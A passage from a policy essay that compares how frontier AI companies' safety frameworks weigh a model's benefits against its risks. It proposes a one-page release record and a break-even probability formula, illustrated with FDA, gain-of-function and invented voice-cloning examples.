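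METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Companies can also sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI law.

| Framework | Can benefits help justify a release? | When | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | In a report every three to six months | An explanation, and sometimes an analysis of benefits |
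| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Explicitly only for publishing weights | Before release | None specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No stated role | | |
| Meta, 2025 | No role in its risk thresholds | | |
| EU code, July 2025 | No stated role | | |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes furthest in weighing benefits against risks. Its stated aim is for the company's models to do the world more good than harm. Under version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, the company must publish regular Risk Reports that explain whether benefits justify the risks it has found. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision.

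These reports can have little effect on any single release, because Anthropic does not publish one with each launch. When it releases a model much more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis, but only of the risks, and the benefits may not appear in writing until months later.

Anthropic must say more about what the world gains from its existing models, or from more capable ones, if it concludes that AI companies together are imposing a high level of risk and it wants to go ahead partly because rivals' models would be dangerous anyway. If the argument about rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must also approve the report.

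In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It listed benefits that came from being a leading AI company, including discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, safety methods that other developers can copy, advice to governments, and research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. Anthropic did not estimate the value of any of these or discuss what users lose when a release comes late. The list may help show that the world is better off with Anthropic in it, but it cannot help anyone decide whether to release a model in April or June. Anthropic was more willing to quantify harm, and sometimes made rough estimates of expected damage when it chose which threats to study.

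Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic reached the same conclusion in August. The benefits he lists from that report include the company's handling of Mythos Preview, including the long delay. His list doesn't mention the people who went without the model. He says Anthropic "cannot be objective" about whether its work passes the test.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may release a model with a dangerous capability only if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get access and what rival models can already do. The framework explicitly mentions benefits only in its rules for protecting weights from theft, which the company may relax if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. That exception is sensible,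 since nobody needs to guard weights that anyone can download. But the framework has no stated way for Google DeepMind to cite benefits when it releases a hosted model, which it could later withdraw, unlike published weights.

Benefits also enter release decisions less directly, through the choice of safeguards. Google DeepMind wants safeguards to be proportionate, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and recommends only moderate security for some capabilities because stricter measures would slow innovation. It does not say by how much. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the latest update, objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

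OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens by saying that capable AI systems "create significant benefits and also bring new risks". OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach, and repeated the observation in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The release test is about severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An internal group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to release. The leaders may consider benefits when they accept that risk, but they don't have to record them.

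OpenAI once promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that after a 2025 policy update, the company could release even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. A rival's release reduces both the harm that waiting prevents and the benefit that users lose by waiting, but OpenAI's rule considers only the harm.

If a model would make possible a catastrophe that nobody could cause without it, Meta's 2025 framework requires the company to stop development until it can reduce the risk. If the model would help substantially but not decisively in causing one, Meta keeps it inside the company. Both thresholds depend on how dangerous the model is rather than how useful it is. Under the EU code, a company must define in advance how much risk it will accept, with a margin for error, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. A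 company could perhaps consider benefits when it defines "acceptable", but the code does not require it to estimate them.

### A fixed limit or a balance

A fixed limit forbids a release above a certain level of risk, however useful the model is. If a developer instead weighs risks against benefits, it may accept more risk when the benefits are greater.

The drawback of a limit is that it ignores benefits. Suppose a rule bars any release with more than a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. A hypothetical model with a 0.9% chance would pass, although its expected harm is $90 million and it would bring users only $5 million. A second model with a 1.1% chance would fail, although it would bring users $2 billion and its expected harm is $110 million. Weighing expected harm against benefits would reverse both decisions.

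The main argument for a risk limit is that, without one, the company weighs the benefits and risks itself. If it does this just before a launch, it has a reason to find large benefits, and it knows far more about its customers than anyone who might dispute its figures. It can set a limit earlier, before it has a finished model and impatient customers, and outsiders can later check whether it kept to it. A limit also protects people who never agreed to bear the risk, such as those phoned by a fraudster who has cloned a relative's voice. They may reasonably object that a stranger's gain does not compensate them.

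The worry about inflated benefits is realistic, because a company can exaggerate without saying anything false. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) writes that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, when it used to take up to a day, and that defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws. Both are worthwhile, but the first claim compares AI with the old way of working instead of with an earlier model, and the second counts flaws whether or not they were patched.

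Limits have a different weakness in that companies rewrite them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has a clear lead over competitors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

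Anthropic has since revised individual thresholds, in April, May and July. Mowshowitz expects any leading lab to change its threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He would prefer labs to honour the threshold even then, because labs in a hurry to release something are likely to rationalise.

Developers could set a firm limit on risk and weigh benefits against harm below that limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial dangers, uses three bands of risk. It normally treats a yearly chance of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, whatever the benefits. It asks for little further action below one in a million. In between, operators must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. An AI company could similarly limit the acceptable chance of mass deaths, as long as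 it set the limit before it had a model to sell.

### The FDA's benefit-risk framework

Drug reviewers often have to compare things that have no common unit, such as fewer attacks of an illness and a rare fatal infection. In 2012 Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured way of doing this. Its reviewers now fill in a table with four rows:

| Subject | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
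|---|---|---|
| The condition | How it affects patients, and how badly | How serious the need is |
| Current treatments | How well they work and for whom | What patients still lack |
| Benefit | What the trials found | How much it matters to patients |
| Risk and risk management | Side effects, and what the trials could have missed | Whether warnings or restrictions would help |

The second row of the FDA's table covers the next-best alternative, which release documents usually omit. Reviewers enter numbers where trials have produced them but do not have to combine them into a score, though the FDA's 2023 guidance allows a formal calculation in difficult cases. They then explain in a few paragraphs how they reached their decision.

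The FDA faced this kind of choice over natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, some years before it had the table. In trials the drug reduced relapses by about two-thirds. It could also cause a brain infection that often kills or disables, so the manufacturer suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval. Investigators later estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 patients over 18 months. In June 2006 the FDA let the drug return under a restricted programme, mainly for patients for whom other treatments had failed. They were losing the most from the suspension because they had the worst alternatives.

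There is no formula for how many prevented relapses would justify one brain infection, and the FDA did not need one to reach a sensible decision. It needed to know which patients had no good alternative and whether it could make the drug available to them without making it available to everyone. But with a table written in words, two reviewers can agree on every entry and still disagree about approval, and a reader can't easily tell whether the agency treats similar drugs alike. Montazerhodjat and Lo's severity scores were an attempt to put benefits and harms on a common scale.

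### The Gryphon study of virus research

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Scientists disagreed about whether the work would help prevent a pandemic or might start one. The government commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which published *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* in 2016.

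Gryphon calculated the risk of accidents by modelling a chain of events in which a laboratory worker makes a mistake, catches the virus and infects people outside, and the outbreak then spreads. Too little was known about how often laboratory staff make mistakes to predict the number of accidents reliably, so Gryphon concentrated on how much riskier a modified virus would be than the ordinary strain in the same laboratory. Its analysis of theft and deliberate attacks was only partly numerical.

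Gryphon described the benefits in words. For each kind of experiment, it asked what the results might contribute to vaccines, drugs or the monitoring of animal viruses, and whether a safer experiment could provide the same knowledge. This was defensible because it is hard to predict what basic research will lead to, or when, but it meant that nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits. In 2017 the government replaced the funding pause with a review in which officials must judge whether the potential benefits justify the risks and whether an equally good, safer method exists.

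An AI developer can use the same relative comparison. It may not know how many crimes a new model would assist, but it can test how much more the model helps a would-be criminal than the one already on sale. It also has less excuse than virologists for describing benefits only in words. They cannot survey the people who would benefit from a vaccine that may never exist, but a developer can lend a model to 1,000 customers for a month and ask what it was worth to them.

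### A record that fits on one page

Before each release decision, a developer could fill in a short record with these entries:

- **Options.** Hold the model, restrict access, stage the release or release it generally. A choice between only holding and releasing hides the most useful possibilities.
- **Users affected.** How many people would gain, divided into groups that would gain very different amounts.
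- **Next-best alternative.** What each group uses in the meantime.
- **Benefit and harm.** A low and a high estimate of each for every option, over the same period.
- **Who bears each.** Which people gain, which people get hurt, and what the company itself stands to win or lose.
- **What would change the decision.** A test result or an event, written down in advance.
- **Review date.** A day on which the developer must decide again, which is not a promise to release.
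- **Author.** Somebody who does not gain from either outcome.

The last entry is the hardest to arrange. Most employees of an AI company would gain from a successful launch, especially if they own shares, and safety staff may have reputations that depend on caution. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company. However, it requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Reviewers must be experts in dangerous capabilities, but they don't have to know anything about what users lose when a release is held back.

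Outside reviewers may still need the company's permission to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Still, an author who expected a veto might write more cautiously. The reviewers expected different terms in future. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders meant to have access much like an employee's. One of these evaluators could write the record with someone who knows the users, such as a hospital speech therapist in the case of voice cloning.

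### The record for a voice cloning system

Suppose a company has a model that copies a voice from 15 seconds of audio, and must decide what to do with it for the next six months. Every number in the two tables below is invented.

| Group | People (invented) | Next-best alternative | Extra value per person per month (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who lost their speech suddenly | 2,000 | A speech device with a stock voice | $50 to $1,000 |
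| Video translators and other businesses | 200,000 | A start-up's cloning service | $1 to $5 |

The company has four options. In a restricted release, hospitals confirm whose voice is on an old recording, which reaches half of the patients. A staged release adds businesses whose speakers record a sentence giving consent, which three-quarters of businesses can arrange. In a general release, anyone can clone a voice after ticking a box to say they have permission.

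| Option | Benefit over six months (invented) | Extra fraud over six months (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | $0 | $0 |
| Restricted access | $0.3 million to $6 million | $0 to $0.1 million |
| Staged release | $1.2 million to $10.5 million | $0.2 million to $3 million |
| General release | $1.8 million to $18 million | $2 million to $60 million |

The rest of the record might read as follows:

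- **Who bears each.** Patients and businesses gain. The victims of fraud are mostly people who never used the model. The company earns fees and pays for almost none of the fraud.
- **Decision.** Restricted access through hospitals, starting now.
- **What would change it.** Hired testers will try to get past the spoken consent check. If the results suggest that opening the model to businesses would add less than $0.9 million of fraud over six months, the company will do so. If impostors get through the hospital scheme, it will stop accepting new voices.
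- **Review date.** 31 March 2027.
- **Author.** A speech therapist and a fraud investigator, whom the company pays a fixed fee whatever they recommend.

Restricted access is better than a hold at both ends of the ranges, because even its lowest benefit is greater than the highest losses from extra fraud. The gap at the low end is only $200,000, so the company would need to check that running the hospital scheme costs less than that. It can decide this without knowing whether a cloned voice is worth $50 a month to a patient or $1,000.

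The $0.9 million threshold is the least that businesses would gain, 150,000 × 6 × $1. Adding businesses is worthwhile if it costs less than that, even at the lowest estimate of the benefit. General release might be the best option or by far the worst, and the range for fraud is too wide to tell which. The company should therefore test the consent check instead of refining its estimate of what translators would pay.

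### The break-even probability

When the feared harm is one large disaster, it is often easier to ask how likely the disaster would have to be for waiting to make sense. Let p be the probability that releasing the model now leads to the disaster, H the cost of the disaster, r the share of the expected harm that waiting would avoid, and L the benefit that users lose. Waiting prevents p × H × r of expected harm, so it is worthwhile when that exceeds L. The two are equal at:

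p* = L / (H × r)

If waiting causes the $180 million loss from the first section's example and avoids 70% of the harm from a $10 billion disaster, p* is 180 / (10,000 × 0.7), or about 2.6%. The developer should wait if it thinks the probability of disaster is higher than that, and release the model if it thinks it is lower. A developer that can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 2% can still decide to release, because both are below 2.6%.

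Doubling H or r halves the break-even probability, and doubling L doubles it. No input has more influence than another in the formula itself, so the one that decides the matter is the one with the widest range of plausible values. In this table each input changes while the other two keep their starting values:

| Input | Range (invented) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost, L | $36 million to $360 million | 0.5% to 5.1% |
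| Share of harm avoided, r | 90% to 5% | 2.0% to 36% |
| Cost of the disaster, H | $100 billion to $1 billion | 0.26% to 26% |

In this case, the decision depends on how much the disaster would cost. A one-in-100 risk of a $100 billion disaster easily justifies the wait, but even a one-in-five risk of a $1 billion disaster does not. A developer should therefore begin by saying exactly which disaster it fears, since "a serious cyberattack" could describe either.

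The share of harm that waiting would avoid, r, can also settle the question, because it is the only one of the three quantities that can plausibly fall to zero. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, for example, waiting may avoid no harm, and then it isn't justified however likely a disaster is. Developers have said little about r in their release documents, though they are better placed to estimate it than to predict how much damage a disaster would do.

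A company could make a release look justified by inflating the benefits. If it reported a loss of $1.8 billion instead of $180 million, the break-even probability would rise to 26%, and very few models would look dangerous enough to hold. This is one reason to publish the parts of L as well as the total, so that readers can check the number of users and the next-best alternative. The company should also compare its forecast with what users did after the release. If it overstated the benefits, readers can discount its next estimate.

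### Is this false precision?

The threshold is better written as "about one in 40" than as 2.6%, because nobody could defend 2.6% against 2.4% or 3%. The lab should also record ranges. If the plausible range for p includes the break-even point, the lab should record that the estimate does not settle the question.

A committee that leaves the numbers out is still making a judgement about the risk. If it holds back the model in this example and accepts the other inputs, it is acting as though the risk is above one in 40. If its members think the risk is nearer one in 1,000, they have either made a mistake or are worried about something they have not written down, and the calculation gives them a reason to find out which.

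Publishing numbers also lets critics dispute specific estimates. In its August report, Anthropic divided the risk from new biological weapons into steps. As Mowshowitz reports them, each well-resourced group has a 1–10% chance of trying to make such a weapon and a 1–10% chance of succeeding, and a finished weapon has a 5–20% chance per decade of being used. Multiplying these gives each group between a one in 200,000 and a one in 500 chance of making a weapon that is then used. Anthropic also cited overall estimates of one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, the range that ten such groups would produce.

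Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are far too low. He asks how many groups Anthropic had in mind and how many attempts each could make, doubts that accidental releases are so unlikely, and warns against treating the top of an uncertain range as the highest possible value. He could not have been nearly so specific if Anthropic had only called the risk "low".

The objection is right about how people use numbers. A journalist may quote the 2.6% without the assumptions, and a manager may give more weight to a benefit with a dollar figure than to one described in words. Gryphon's readers had the reverse problem, since they were given calculations for the risks and descriptions for the benefits. Expressing both sides in the same form helps. If a developer can describe the harm only in words, it should probably present the benefits as the number of people who would use the model and what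 they would do with it, without a dollar total.

### When a catastrophe swamps the estimate

If a disaster could cost $100 trillion, it may seem pointless to work out whether users lose $180 million or $360 million.

The loss to users can still outweigh the harm prevented if the disaster is unlikely enough. Suppose a new biological weapon would do $100 trillion of damage, and holding one model for four months would avoid only 7% of the risk during that time, since other models and human experts would provide most of the same help. With a $180 million loss to users, the break-even probability of the disaster in those four months is 180 million / (100 trillion × 0.07), or about 0.0026%. If the risk is spread evenly over a decade, the estimates Anthropic cited give a four-month probability between 0.00017% and 0.067%. Across that range, the harm prevented by the hold varies from about one-fifteenth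 of what users lose to about 26 times as much.

A developer in that position knows that its decision depends on the probability and on the 7%, and that a better survey of users would not help. Some people will conclude that it should withhold the model whenever the range is this wide, because extinction or mass death is worse than a dollar estimate suggests. That is a reasonable argument for a fixed limit on catastrophic risk, but not for withholding every model that somebody calls dangerous. OpenAI could not rule out every disaster when it released GPT-2, and it would never have released the model under a rule that any conceivable catastrophe outweighs all benefits. The same reasoning can favour releasing a model too early. If Amodei is right about the diseases that AI could cure, someone could claim that a tiny chance of bringing the cures forward outweighs any ordinary harm from a release.

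Benefit estimates are still useful when catastrophic risk dominates, because there is usually more than one way to reduce that risk. Suppose a model carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, or $1 billion of expected harm, and all the danger comes from its knowledge of biology. The developer could delay the whole model by four months or release it with a filter that blocks most questions about biology.

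| Option (all numbers invented) | Expected harm avoided | Benefit lost | Net gain over full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole model | $700 million | $180 million | $520 million |
| Release with a biology filter | $650 million | $9 million | $641 million |

A developer that looked only at the harm would hold the model, which is the slightly safer choice. If it also counted the benefit, it would release the model with the filter, which is better by $121 million because 95% of the value to users comes from uses outside biology. The researchers whose questions the filter blocks would bear the remaining $9 million loss, which the developer could reduce by giving them restricted access.
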